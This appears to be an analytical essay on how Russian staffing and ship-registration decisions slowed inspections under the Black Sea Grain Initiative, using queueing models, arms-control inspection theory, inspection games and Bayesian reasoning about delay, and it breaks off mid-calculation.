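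For BlackSeaNews' *The “grain corridor”*, a Ukrainian monitoring group tried to find out when the delays began by measuring how long 69 ships that left the port of Chornomorsk in September stayed in the Sea of Marmara. The average stay was 54 hours until 18 September and 272 hours, or more than 11 days, for the rest of the month. The group concluded that on 17 or 18 September the Kremlin had ordered its inspectors to slow down.

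The ship tracks are good evidence of the delay, but the claim that it was ordered is a guess based on its timing and on who stood to gain. The monthly figures do not fit that guess especially well, since the teams completed more inspections per day in September and October than at any other time. Departures from Ukraine had risen from 63 ships in August to 178 in September, so a queue could have formed even if every inspector had been willing. Russia might still have contributed to the queue by refusing to staff more teams, but the waiting times alone are not enough to establish that.

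On 24 October, Ukraine's foreign ministry accused the Russian inspectors of "significantly prolonging the inspection of vessels", S&P Global reported.

### Three days without Russian inspectors

The United Nations (2022) reported that on 29 October the Russian delegation told the UN coordinator it was worried about the safety of ship movements, and that the Centre could not agree on any movements for the next day. On 30 October Russia suspended its participation, including in inspections, "for an indefinite time", but offered to keep talking to the UN and Turkish delegations and to deal with urgent decisions remotely.

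At that point 97 loaded ships and 15 empty ones were waiting for inspection around Istanbul. According to the United Nations (2022), the UN and Turkish delegations proposed to send out ten teams of their own the next day to inspect 40 loaded ships. Ukraine accepted the plan. The UN informed Russia but did not wait for its consent.

UN and Turkish inspectors completed 46 inspections on 31 October (United Nations, 2022). On 1 November they completed 36 more and broke off two others because of problems with fumigated cargo (United Nations, 2022). They completed another five on 2 November. When Russia returned on 3 November, the queue for inspection was much shorter. More than 120 ships were still waiting, most of them bound for Ukraine (United Nations, 2022). The UN and Turkish teams had inspected only ships leaving Ukraine.

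The joint teams had completed 11 inspections on 30 October, so output more than quadrupled in a day. Doubling the number of teams explains only part of the increase, because the five teams working in late October averaged about two inspections each, while the ten UN and Turkish teams averaged between four and five. Nobody from either warring state had to be on board, and the loaded ships were already at anchor. The counts do not show how thorough the inspections were, or whether the inspectors could have kept up the pace for months.

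The arrangement broke the rule that every inspection team include all parties. The UN called it "a temporary and extraordinary measure" and promised to share the inspection reports with both the Russian and Ukrainian delegations.

The ships also proved easier to inspect than to move. Fourteen crossed the corridor on 31 October under a plan that Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN had agreed, and that Russia knew about but had not agreed to. Three were crossing on 1 November, and the Centre planned no movements for 2 November. The UN gave no reason in its announcement, but Turkish inspectors could not replace Russia's promise not to attack the ships.

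*Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2022), by Ukraine's Ministry of Infrastructure, claims that exports in the first three months could have been 30–40% higher if Russia had not blocked inspections. The ministry did not show how it calculated this figure.

### Five teams or three

The agreement renewed automatically on 19 November, but inspections did not return to their October pace. Vasyl Bodnar, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara, blamed Russia for refusing to speed up the checks or staff more than three teams, and said Russian inspectors were slowing the work "probably with intent".

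Aleksey Erkhov, his Russian counterpart, said in a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Shipping News that the deal required three teams and that Russia had chosen the size of its delegation accordingly. He said Russia was nonetheless sending people to one or two extra teams a day as a "gesture of goodwill", by cutting into its inspectors' rest time. According to Erkhov, the length of a visit depended on objective factors, and it could be shortened only by making the inspection a formality, which Ukraine wanted and Russia would not accept.

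Keaten reports that, according to Ukraine's infrastructure ministry, Russia had cut the number of inspection teams from five to three and never explained why. The two sides therefore largely agreed that the Centre had once had more than three teams, but Ukraine treated five as the normal number, while Russia saw three as its obligation and any more as a favour.

The published agreement cannot settle this because it does not specify a number of teams. If the parties agreed to three, they must have done so separately. The extra teams Erkhov described are hard to reconcile with a statement by Ismini Palla, the UN's spokesperson at the Centre, that three teams had been operating for the previous two weeks. But if three was the agreed number, Russia could fully meet its obligation and still leave a hundred ships at anchor.

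The ministry also complained that Russian inspectors prolonged their visits by checking the ships' performance. If so, they went well beyond the teams' main task of looking for unauthorised cargo and people. But the agreement called this task their "primary responsibility", so an inspector could argue that other checks were allowed.

By January more than 100 ships were waiting, and ships that applied to join waited an average of 21 days for inspection. Samantha Power, who ran the American aid agency USAID, said idle crews had raised the cost of exporting and shipping by 20%. A Russian spokesman in Geneva denied that Russia was deliberately slowing inspections and said it was keeping to the agreed daily number. The UN's deputy spokesman urged all parties to reduce the backlog and did not blame any of them.

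### Refusing to register ships

In March 2023 the parties disagreed about how long they had extended the agreement. Ukraine said 120 days, and Russia said 60. The text supported Ukraine's reading, since it provides for renewal "for the same period" unless a party wants to end or change the agreement. But Russia could end the agreement altogether, so everyone had to treat Russia's date of 18 May as a deadline.

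The teams carried out no inspections on 11 April. The United Nations' *Note to Correspondents* attributed this to the parties needing more time to agree on "operational priorities". Two days later, the Russian foreign ministry blamed the UN and Ukraine. It said that 28 ships with more than a million tons of food were waiting for inspection, but that UN staff had refused to schedule them because the staff were supporting Ukraine's demand to register more ships, according to a statement quoted in BlackSeaNews' *The grain corridor in the Black Sea in April-May 2023* (2023). The ministry also complained that ships were arriving without proper registration and that Ukrainian port authorities were making money by deciding which ships went first, according to Fastmarkets' *Russia restates its demands for grain deal extension*.

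The complaint about scheduling makes some sense, because if Russia was willing to inspect the loaded ships, somebody else was holding up a million tons of food. But a plan with only loaded ships would have suited Russia. Each one that left would have shortened the queue, and with no empty ships going in, the Ukrainian ports would soon have had no ships to load. Inspections stopped again on 17 and 18 April. They resumed on the 19th once the Russian and Ukrainian delegations had "agreed on new vessels", Palla told Interfax (*Ship inspections under Black Sea Grain Initiative resume*, 2023). The dispute had evidently been about registration.

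If Ukrainian officials were selling places on the country's daily list of ships, as alleged, the list's order meant little and Russia had some excuse for choosing ships itself. Ukraine, in turn, accused Russia of ignoring the queue. According to the Ukrainian ministry, as reported in CFTS's *Russia allows only 2 ships to enter Ukrainian ports via grain corridor* (2023), Russian representatives registered two ships on 4 June that had applied that day and passed over 56 that were already waiting, some for more than three months. The ministry said that the Centre's rules gave priority to the ships that had waited longest, and that Russian inspectors usually carried out no more than half of the inspection plan they had agreed to. The UN reported the failures to agree in its updates but did not say whose order was right.

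The size of the backlog was also less clear than the headlines suggested. On 8 May Ukraine counted 62 ships waiting to sail to its ports but had sent the Centre only eight applications, according to the *Update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023). Most of the ships at anchor were therefore not yet formally waiting for a Russian decision. Ukraine may have held back the other applications because it expected a refusal. By 15 June the Centre had 42 applications.

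The stoppages grew longer. BlackSeaNews found that no ship reached the Ukrainian ports between 9 and 20 May, the longest gap since the agreement began. On 18 May, Russia agreed to continue the deal for another 60 days. The United Nations (2023) reported that the Centre went from three inspection teams to two a week later, and that the parties could not agree to register any new ships on 25 May. They registered two the next day, one of them for the World Food Programme. From 1 to 4 June, the Centre carried out no inspections because the parties could not agree on which ships to inspect. On eight days in the first half of June, they could not all agree to register new ships.

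### Grain for ammonia

Russia was limiting registrations for the port of Yuzhny, which Ukrainians call Pivdennyi, until ammonia moved. The Centre had not registered any ship for the port since 29 April. Yuzhny had handled more than a third of all exports under the agreement. A pipeline from Togliatti in Russia ends there, and Russia exported ammonia through it until the war stopped the flow.

Russia argued that the parties had agreed to allow exports of ammonia as well as grain. Clause 3 of the agreement gives its purpose as the export of "grain and related foodstuffs and fertilizers, including ammonia" from the three ports. The Russian Foreign Ministry, in its *Press release on the situation around the Istanbul Agreements* (2023), read this as covering 24,000 tons of ammonia already in storage at the port. It conceded that the clause did not directly provide for new ammonia to arrive by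 pipeline, but argued that the agreement's logic implied this because new grain had been arriving at the ports all along.

That argument is reasonable up to a point, since the agreement covers ammonia and none was exported under it. But the text neither obliges Ukraine to reopen a pipeline across its territory nor makes grain exports conditional on ammonia. Ukraine regarded transit as a separate matter. *Ukraine Says Russia Again Blocking Black Sea Grain Export Deal* (Polityuk, 2023) reports that a Ukrainian government source told Reuters Kyiv would consider allowing transit if the agreement included more ports and more kinds of cargo. So both governments were using ammonia to bargain, but only Russia was keeping ships out of a port to do it.

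The pipeline was damaged on or shortly before 5 June. Russia accused Ukraine of blowing it up, and the UN said only that it did not know the pipeline's condition. After that, Ukraine might not have been able to meet Russia's demand quickly even if it had wanted to.

Ammonia was one of five demands Russia had made in April. The others were to reconnect its state agricultural bank to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, restore supplies of farm machinery and parts, lift restrictions on insurance and access to ports, and unfreeze the assets of Russian food and fertiliser companies. Russia said all five came from a separate memorandum it had signed with the UN on the same day as the grain agreement, and it regarded the two documents as a package. But the memorandum does not contain Russia's list, as BlackSeaNews points out. The UN Secretariat promised only "efforts"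 to remove obstacles, and the memorandum created no rights or obligations under international law. The UN could not lift sanctions imposed by others, and no delegation at the Centre could meet most of the demands by changing how it inspected ships.

### The end of the agreement

Russia announced on 4 July that it saw no grounds for another extension. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) promised to help ships already taking part finish their voyages and leave the Black Sea in time. Russia admitted no new ones. The parties had last approved a ship on 27 June, and the teams carried out no inbound inspections in the first half of July. By 15 July only the *TQ Samsun* was left, loading in Odesa, while 29 ships that had applied were still waiting in Turkish waters for approval from all the parties.

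On 17 July Russia formally objected to an extension under paragraph H, the renewal clause, which let it end the agreement without proving that anyone had broken it. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) nevertheless justifies the decision on the grounds that Ukraine had used the corridor as cover for attacks on Russian targets, that nobody had met Russia's five demands, and that a supposedly humanitarian scheme had become commercial. By the ministry's count, 26.3 million of the 32.8 million tons had gone to countries with high or above-average incomes, and less than 3% to the poorest.

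According to UN figures, most of the food went to richer countries, but the agreement did not specify destinations. The UN said low-income countries' share was the same as their share of Ukraine's exports before the war.

When Russia objected, it also withdrew its guarantees of safe passage and declared the north-western Black Sea dangerous again (Rudnik, Matuszak and Michalski, 2023, *Russia's game with the West*). The Centre had no further work. Ukraine later increased its agricultural exports without Russian cooperation, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Need a New Black Sea Grain Initiative?*, and so without Russian inspectors.

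## Why can one slow party cut the output of a whole inspection system?

While the grain deal lasted, every inspection team at Istanbul had to include a Russian inspector, and every new ship needed Russia's approval. The teams could therefore inspect no more ships than Russia would staff and approve, however many people the other delegations sent. The same limit applies to any body that needs staff and consent from every party, and simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how much one party can reduce the body's output.

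### The smallest contingent

Suppose that four parties offer 3, 10, 10 and 12 inspectors, and that every team needs one from each party. They can form only three teams, and 23 inspectors stay ashore. If the contingents are $n_1$ to $n_4$, the number of teams $k$ is

$$k = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4).$$

Extra inspectors help only if they come from the party with the fewest.

At Istanbul the slow party was almost certainly Russia. The UN and Türkiye could not have been short of people, because they offered ten teams at a day's notice when Russia walked out. Ukraine itself complained that there were too few teams, and Russia's ambassador said that Russia had sized its delegation for three teams. In S&P Global's *Weekly Ukrainian seaborne grain flows reach fresh quarterly lows* (2022), a spokesperson for the Joint Coordination Centre said that the UN had asked for more teams but the number had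 not gone up.

One more inspection team could noticeably speed up the work. In mid-October 2022 the Centre added a fifth team, and that weekend the teams checked at least 12 ships a day, up from seven to nine earlier in the week. The backlog fell from 156 ships on the Friday to 131 on the Tuesday, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Backlog of Ukrainian Grain Ships Eases as Checks Speed Up*.

### Approvals in series

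A ship also had to be registered and put on an inspection plan before any team could board it. When steps follow one another, the slowest limits how many ships can get through them all. If the delegations register two new ships a day, the teams will soon inspect only two empty ships a day on the way in and, some time later, two loaded ones a day on the way out. That makes four inspections a day, even if there are enough teams for twenty.

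The number of ships admitted could be even lower than the slowest party's count, because the delegations approved ships by name. A ship got in only if every party had approved it, so if one party had approved five ships and another had approved five different ones, none would have got in. UkrAgroConsult's *Russia partially unblocks the work of the “grain corridor”* reports Ukraine's claim that on 30 and 31 May 2023 Russia registered one ship while the other parties confirmed ten. Ukraine's infrastructure ministry then said that no registered ships were left to include in an inspection plan, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Russia has blocked registration of incoming fleet to all Ukrainian ports*.

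A block at an early step also hides part of the backlog, because ships wait outside the official queue while the inspectors run out of work. On 26 May 2023, only 11 of the 54 ships that Ukraine counted as waiting had applications with the Centre, according to the UN (2023).

### The length of a visit

In *What the inspection of a ship taught us about the deal*, Tanis (2022) describes a visit to the *Tzarevich*, which was carrying 10,000 tons of sunflower meal to Bulgaria. The inspectors came by small boat and climbed a 40-foot rope ladder. They started with the paperwork in the captain's office, then checked the bridge, the crew's quarters, the galley and the holds, where they had to wade through loose meal. The Russian inspector took a sample for his own records. Everyone then returned to the captain's office to go through the checklist again. A UN inspector told Tanis that a visit could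 take up to four hours.

The inspectors arrive and leave together, so the visit lasts as long as the slowest of them wants. If $k$ teams each work $H$ hours a day, and each ship takes $s$ hours to inspect and $t$ hours to reach, then

$$\text{inspections per day} = k \times \frac{H}{s+t}.$$

Suppose an inspection team works ten hours a day and spends one hour travelling per ship. Those two numbers are invented, but the visit lengths used here are the UN's averages for 2023, about 2.2 hours in February and 4.2 hours in July. A team can then complete $10/3.2 \approx 3.1$ inspections a day at the February length and $10/5.2 \approx 1.9$ at the July length. If the number of teams also drops from three to two, the total falls from 9.4 inspections a day to 3.8. Together, two changes that each look moderate cut output by 59%.

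The real loss could be larger because a team has to finish an inspection on the day it starts. Two visits of 4.2 hours, plus travel, take 10 hours and 24 minutes, which is 24 minutes longer than the working day. A team that refuses to work overtime therefore completes one inspection that day instead of two.

The illustration overestimates how many inspections the teams could complete. Three teams completed 5.3 a day in February, well below the illustration's 9.4. The calculation would match the actual rate if each ship took a team nearly three and a half hours beyond the visit itself, because of travel, bad weather, failed attempts and waiting. With the same allowance, two teams making visits of July's length would complete about 2.6 inspections a day.

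But in the first half of July they completed 0.8. Slow visits and missing teams can't explain a figure that low, so the bottleneck must have been somewhere else. Other UN figures suggest it was registration. The parties had approved no new ship since 27 June, according to the UN (2023), so the teams were running out of ships to inspect. This may also be why July's visits were long, since a team with one ship to inspect all day has no reason to hurry.

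### From backlog to waiting time

Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, write it as

$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the average number of items in the system, $\lambda$ the average number arriving per day and $W$ the average time each one stays. One of their examples is a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. She must be taking three days to reply.

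If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, ships leave as fast as they arrive, so waiting time equals backlog divided by throughput. This gives a rough check on the waits reported at Istanbul:

| Date | Ships waiting | Inspections per day | Backlog / throughput | Reported average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2022 | 120 | 11 | 11 days | 9 days (loaded ships) |
| January 2023 | Over 100 | 5.3 | Over 19 days | 21 days |
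| February 2023 | 152 | 6 | 25 days | 28 days |

The October figures come from the UN (2022), the January ones from Keaten and the February ones from PBS's *Ukrainian grain shipments drop as officials blame Russia for inspection backlog*.

The fit is partly luck, because the calculation lumps empty and loaded ships together. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law also holds for each class of item separately. On 18 December 2022, 65 of the 84 waiting ships were empty and 19 were loaded, according to S&P Global's report that month. At December's rates of 3.1 inbound and 3.4 outbound inspections a day, the law gives a wait of 21 days for an empty ship and under six for a loaded one.

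The same calculation for loaded ships in October matches the reported wait less closely. A Reuters count carried by gCaptain put 97 loaded ships in the queue on 10 October. At that month's rate of 6.3 outbound inspections a day, inspecting them all would have taken 15 days, but the UN reported a wait of nine. The UN figure covered ships that had already reached the front of the queue, which had joined when it was shorter. When a queue is growing, the latest reported wait is shorter than the wait a newly arrived ship will face.

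Little's law does not depend on the order in which inspectors take the ships. If Russia moved favoured ships ahead of others, as Ukraine alleged, that alone would not have lengthened the average wait much, but it would have determined which owners' ships waited longest. On 10 October one ship had been waiting for 35 days.

Each ship also had to queue twice. Lloyd's List's *Grain corridor requires 25 daily inspections to solve ship backlog* cites a European Business Association estimate for a round trip in early October: nine days of waiting on each leg, three days to sail to port, three to load and two to return, which the association rounded to about 25 days. Without the waits, the trip would take eight days, so a ship could have made about three trips in the same time.

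### How many inspections would have been enough?

Most of the first long queue formed because ships left the Ukrainian ports faster than the teams inspected them. According to UN figures, 5.9 ships a day left the ports in September 2022, but the teams inspected only 4.2 outbound ships a day. That shortfall of 1.7 a day adds about 50 loaded ships to the queue in a month.

In the same month the teams inspected 6.2 empty ships a day, and nearly every ship they sent north came back needing a second inspection. In October they shifted their effort to loaded ships. If they had done this earlier, fewer loaded ships would have waited at Istanbul, but more empty ones would have.

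The Centre needed about 12 inspections a day to keep up with September's traffic in both directions. The European Business Association, which was lobbying for more inspections at the time, put the need at 25, and according to Lloyd's List the Centre confirmed that figure. The higher figure makes more sense as a target for clearing the backlog and leaving room for growth. At 25 a day, with traffic still at the September level, the teams would have cleared a backlog of 120 in about nine days.

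The teams never came close to 25 inspections a day. From 17 to 22 October they averaged 9.6, according to Lloyd's List's *Black Sea grain corridor facing delayed journey times of over 27 days*. Amir Abdulla, the UN coordinator, wanted eight teams, which would have completed 17 to 21 inspections a day at October's output per team. He also proposed spot checks of loaded ships instead of full inspections. Reaching 25 would probably have required both changes.

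### Small losses near the limit

When more ships arrive than the teams can inspect, the queue simply keeps growing. A system with slightly more capacity than arrivals can also have long waits, because ships arrive in bunches and some visits overrun. The simplest queue model, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* sets out, gives the average time a ship spends in the system, including its inspection, as

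$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is capacity and $\lambda$ is arrivals, both per day. With ten arrivals a day and capacity for 12, the average is $1/2$ day. If capacity falls to 10.5, the average becomes $1/0.5 = 2$ days. A party that removes an eighth of the capacity has therefore quadrupled the time, and the average number of ships in the system goes from 5 to 20.

The delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, which shrank from 2 ships a day to 0.5. Removing the same 1.5 inspections a day from a system that can handle 20 a day would lengthen the average time from 0.10 to 0.12 days, which hardly anyone would notice. An obstructive party can therefore do the most damage with the least visible effort when the system is already near capacity.

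The formula rests on strong assumptions. NUS's *M/M/1 Model*, a teaching note from the National University of Singapore, lists them:

- Arrivals are random and independent, at a steady average rate.
- Inspection times follow an exponential distribution, in which most visits are short and a few are very long.
- There is a single server, here one team that does all the work.
- The queue has unlimited room, and the supply of ships never runs out.

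The formula also requires arrivals to stay below capacity. These assumptions fit Istanbul poorly, because several teams worked to a plan there and arrivals exceeded capacity for weeks. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue would take months to reach when the gap between arrivals and capacity is so small. Waits would be shorter if ships arrived more evenly and visits varied less, but they would still rise steeply as the gap closed. The half-day and two-day figures therefore only illustrate that steepness.

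### Ten teams without Russians or Ukrainians

Dividing the inspection rate by the number of teams gives some idea of how hard each team worked, or was able to work.

| Period | Teams | Inspections per day | Per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4 to 5 | 10.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| 31 October 2022 (UN and Türkiye only) | 10 | 46 | 4.6 |
| December 2022 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| February 2023 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
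| 1–25 May 2023 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 5–15 June 2023 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Output per team roughly doubled on the day the Russians were absent. Other things had changed too, so the increase doesn't show that Russian inspectors had been wasting half of everyone's time.

The long queue of loaded ships at anchor explains little of the increase. According to the UN (2022), the queue was there the day before too, and the joint teams also inspected only loaded ships that day.

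The Ukrainian inspectors were also absent, as NPR's *A close-up look at Ukraine grain export inspections* (2022) confirms. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing both warring delegations, and these figures cannot show how much of it was due to the Russians. Two delegations can go through a crew list faster than four, even if all four are honest. NPR's reporter found the mood among the inspectors professional and collegial, though they may have behaved better than usual with a journalist present.

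The UN and Turkish teams may also have been less thorough. At 4.6 ships in a ten-hour day, a team has 2 hours and 10 minutes for each ship, including the boat trip. In February, the average visit alone took about that long. So the teams must have worked longer days, had very short trips between ships or made shorter visits. An inspector who wanted to clear a queue could well have checked fewer cabins.

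The two delegations inspected 82 ships from a queue of 97 in two days, then completed only five inspections on 2 November, probably because they were running out of loaded ships that were ready. The episode is good evidence that the Centre could work through a backlog quickly, but weaker evidence of how many ships ten teams could have inspected every day.

### Wind, gas and paperwork

Weather, rather than any delegation, caused some of the delay. Inspectors board by rope ladder and can't work in heavy seas. Bad weather stopped all inspections on 23 October and again on 17 November, when 24 loaded ships were waiting (UN, 2022). Wind and waves also kept every team off the ships on 10 January, according to Interfax's *Black Sea Grain Initiative bulkers unable to leave Ukrainian ports* (2023). gCaptain's *Ukraine Grain Deal Misses Target as Russia Slow-Walks Ship Checks* puts that month's loss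 at a few days. Losing three days would cut a month's output by about 10%.

Other delays began on the ships. Exporters fumigate grain with poisonous gas to kill insects, and inspectors can't safely enter a hold until the crew has ventilated and tested it. Some ships lacked test equipment or had out-of-date documents. About 50 first attempts had failed by early October, or about one in eleven of all attempts. If each failed attempt took as long as a full visit, output would have been about 10% higher had every ship been fully prepared.

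This explanation fits the autumn better than the winter. In December the Centre's spokesperson told S&P Global that the backlog was "predominantly linked" to inspection capacity, with weather also a cause. In late January the Centre complained that ships were refuelling, changing crews or cleaning hulls at the wrong stage of the voyage, but a UN spokesperson said these breaches had not contributed to the delays, according to S&P Global's *Grain flows ease on month as inspection delays remain unresolved* (2023).

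### How much was obstruction?

Rising traffic is enough to explain the queue of September and early October 2022, with or without obstruction by Russia.

Output fell between October and December mostly because the number of teams dropped from four or five to three, while output per team hardly changed. ICS's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor* (2022), a report by an association of shipowners, gives a steady six to seven inspections a day for the first month, when there were also three teams. At December's rate, one or two more teams would have added between two and four inspections a day. Russia would have had to supply only one or two more inspectors at a time, which a country of its size could surely have done. It therefore chose to keep the limit, even if it had never promised more than three teams.

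Between February and May, output per team fell by about 40%. In the ten-hour-day illustration, the longer visits of May (3 hours and 27 minutes on average) would alone have cut output by 28%. Days when the parties could not agree on ships probably account for most of the rest. Ukraine's accusation against the Russian inspectors is plausible, but the averages cannot confirm it because the UN published the length of the visits and not who prolonged them.

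The case is much stronger for July. Even on the cautious estimate, two teams could have done about 2.6 inspections a day. They completed 0.8, so the refusal to register ships prevented roughly two-thirds of the possible inspections. The UN update says only that "all parties" had not approved the 29 pending applications. But Ukraine had proposed the ships, and Russia had already announced that it saw no grounds for extending the deal.

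## Why do parties obstruct, and what does a delay reveal?

Russia had already said publicly what it wanted when it kept ships out of the Ukrainian ports in the summer of 2023. Most obstructing states say less. A host that keeps inspectors waiting at a gate may give no reason, or one that nobody believes, and other governments tend to guess that it has something illegal inside. In Iraq that guess was right for several years and then wrong, but nobody could be sure it was wrong until after the United States had invaded.

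### Four motives

A state that has broken an agreement obstructs to hide the breach.

A state that has kept the agreement may still want to protect secrets the agreement does not cover. Inspectors on their way to a missile that the treaty limits may pass a radar, a code room or the president's residence.

Some parties simply want to impose costs on a rival, which a clearance inspection lets them do by working slowly.

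Others obstruct so that somebody will pay them to stop, as Russia did when it tied ship registrations to ammonia exports.

These motives predict different behaviour. A party that wants leverage has to say what it wants in return for access, because the other side cannot otherwise grant it. A party with an unrelated secret should accept a substitute that protects it, such as a shroud over one machine. A party that is hiding a breach will refuse any substitute that would expose the breach, and may suddenly become helpful once the evidence has gone. A party that wants to burden the other side will resist anything that speeds up the work, even a change that meets its stated objections. These are rough tests, because a party hiding a breach can invent a secret or demand a concession, and a state can have several motives at once.

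### Why an innocent host might refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what else is stored there.

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring catches secret arming, which rises as the first state opens up. A deal needs $\tau$ to be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. But openness also improves the second state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some point that state would do better to break the deal and use what its inspectors have learned. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if

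$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max},$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the least openness that reassures the monitoring state and $\tau_{\max}$ is the most that the host can safely allow. A weapon that a state can build quickly or disguise easily raises the minimum. Other secrets at the same sites lower the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection scheme satisfies both states, even though both would save money by not arming. If inspections gave away nothing else, the model implies that some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

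A party may obstruct inspection to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and safety depended on other countries not knowing. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France, and the French would have learned from an inspector's report of the low stocks how little that promise was worth.

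The INF Treaty overcame this problem. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. It later proposed limiting access to one production facility and using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. That compromise led to the arrangements at the Votkinsk gate. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the risk acceptable.

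Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why states fail to sign agreements, but the same reasoning applies when inspectors arrive. A visit may have become more dangerous for the host since it signed, because relations have worsened or because it has moved something sensitive to the site.

The technology being inspected matters too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they will see more that is unrelated to the inspection.

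| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access, or with none |
| Hard to tell | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". Biotechnology shows the difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building may also contain valuable commercial processes. An inspector has to get close to the equipment to know what it is making, and an honest brewer or drug company has good reason to object.

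The classification is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the count of 24 technologies suggests. Only two have ever been in the easiest cell, and one of those, space technology, moved out around 1970. Vaynman and Volpe also scored the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded. If they are right, delay is least informative where inspectors most need access, because honest hosts in the dead zone have nearly as much reason to obstruct as cheats do.

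Refusal can also make the problem worse, because it leaves the inspecting state with more doubt. That state then asks for more access, which gives the host more to fear. Daley expects this loop in any agreement on AI, and something similar happened in the Cold War. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have told a small underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

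### The inspection game

Mathematicians began to model contests between inspectors and the inspected in the 1960s, for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the basic setting, in which an inspector checks that another party, the inspectee, keeps to legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to have the best possible chance of detecting them, as early as possible.

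In the simplest version, the host chooses whether to comply or violate, and the inspector chooses whether to visit. Neither knows the other's choice. Suppose that a visit always catches a violation in time to prevent harm. Using invented numbers, say the inspector loses 1 whenever it visits and 10 if a violation goes uncaught, while the host gains 2 from an uncaught violation and loses 8 if caught.

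| | Host complies | Host violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, host 0 | Inspector −1, host −8 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, host 0 | Inspector −10, host +2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the host complies. If the host always complies, the inspector has no need to spend resources on visits. If the inspector never visits, the host violates, and then the inspector should visit. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The only equilibrium here is mixed, which means each side chooses at random with a fixed probability.

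To find the probabilities, make each side indifferent between its options. If the inspector visits with probability $q$, a violation brings the host

$$2(1-q) - 8q = 2 - 10q,$$

which is zero, the same as complying, when $q = 0.2$. If the host violates with probability $v$, staying away costs the inspector $10v$ on average and a visit costs 1, so the two are equal when $v = 0.1$. The inspector makes 20% of the possible visits and the host cheats 10% of the time.

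Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the host's penalty rises from 8 to 18, the inspector can cut visits from 20% to 10%, but the host still cheats 10% of the time.

An inspector can do better by announcing a binding rate of visits, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. With the original penalty and a binding rate of 25%, a violation brings the host $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so the host complies. The inspector no longer needs to guess what the host will do, but it must keep making visits even though it expects to find nothing.

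The host's 10% makes more sense as the share of hosts in a similar position who cheat, or as the inspector's degree of doubt about one of them, because governments don't decide at random whether to build a weapon. Inspectors, however, can choose at random, as the Americans at Votkinsk could when they picked missile canisters to open.

### When another day of delay is worth it

The simple game assumes that every visit the inspector decides to make takes place, but a host may be able to delay a visit until the evidence is gone. If the inspector has promised a 25% rate of visits and the host can delay half of them this long, only 12.5% of violations lead to a penalty. A violation then brings the host $2 - 1.25 = 0.75$, so the host once again gains by cheating, provided that the delay itself does it no harm.

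A party has reason to continue for one more day while

$$b > pF,$$

where $b$ is what it gains from that day, $p$ is the chance that the extra day brings a penalty and $F$ is the size of the penalty. For a host that is hiding a breach, $b$ starts high and falls once it has moved the evidence. For an honest host that only needs to cover a few machines, $b$ may run out within hours. For a member of a joint team that is holding up a rival's exports, it hardly falls at all, because the fiftieth day costs the rival about as much as the first. That kind of delay can last for months.

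A large penalty can fail to deter delay if $p$, the daily chance of incurring it, is tiny. Suppose that $F$ is 100 and $p$ is 1%. The expected penalty is 1 a day, so a party that gains 3 a day from delay will continue. Without a stated limit, $p$ tends to stay low because there is no set day on which delay becomes a breach. The other parties have to agree that the fortieth day is unacceptable after accepting the thirty-ninth, and each may prefer to give diplomacy another week. The Istanbul agreement set no minimum number of inspections, so Russia could slow them without missing a required number. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did set deadlines for access.

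### What one delay proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating after a delay from the probability before it and the habits of cheats and honest states. Imagine 1,000 states, of which 100 cheat. Cheats delay inspectors 60% of the time and honest states 20% of the time, so 60 cheats and 180 honest states delay. Of the 240 delays, 60 come from cheats:

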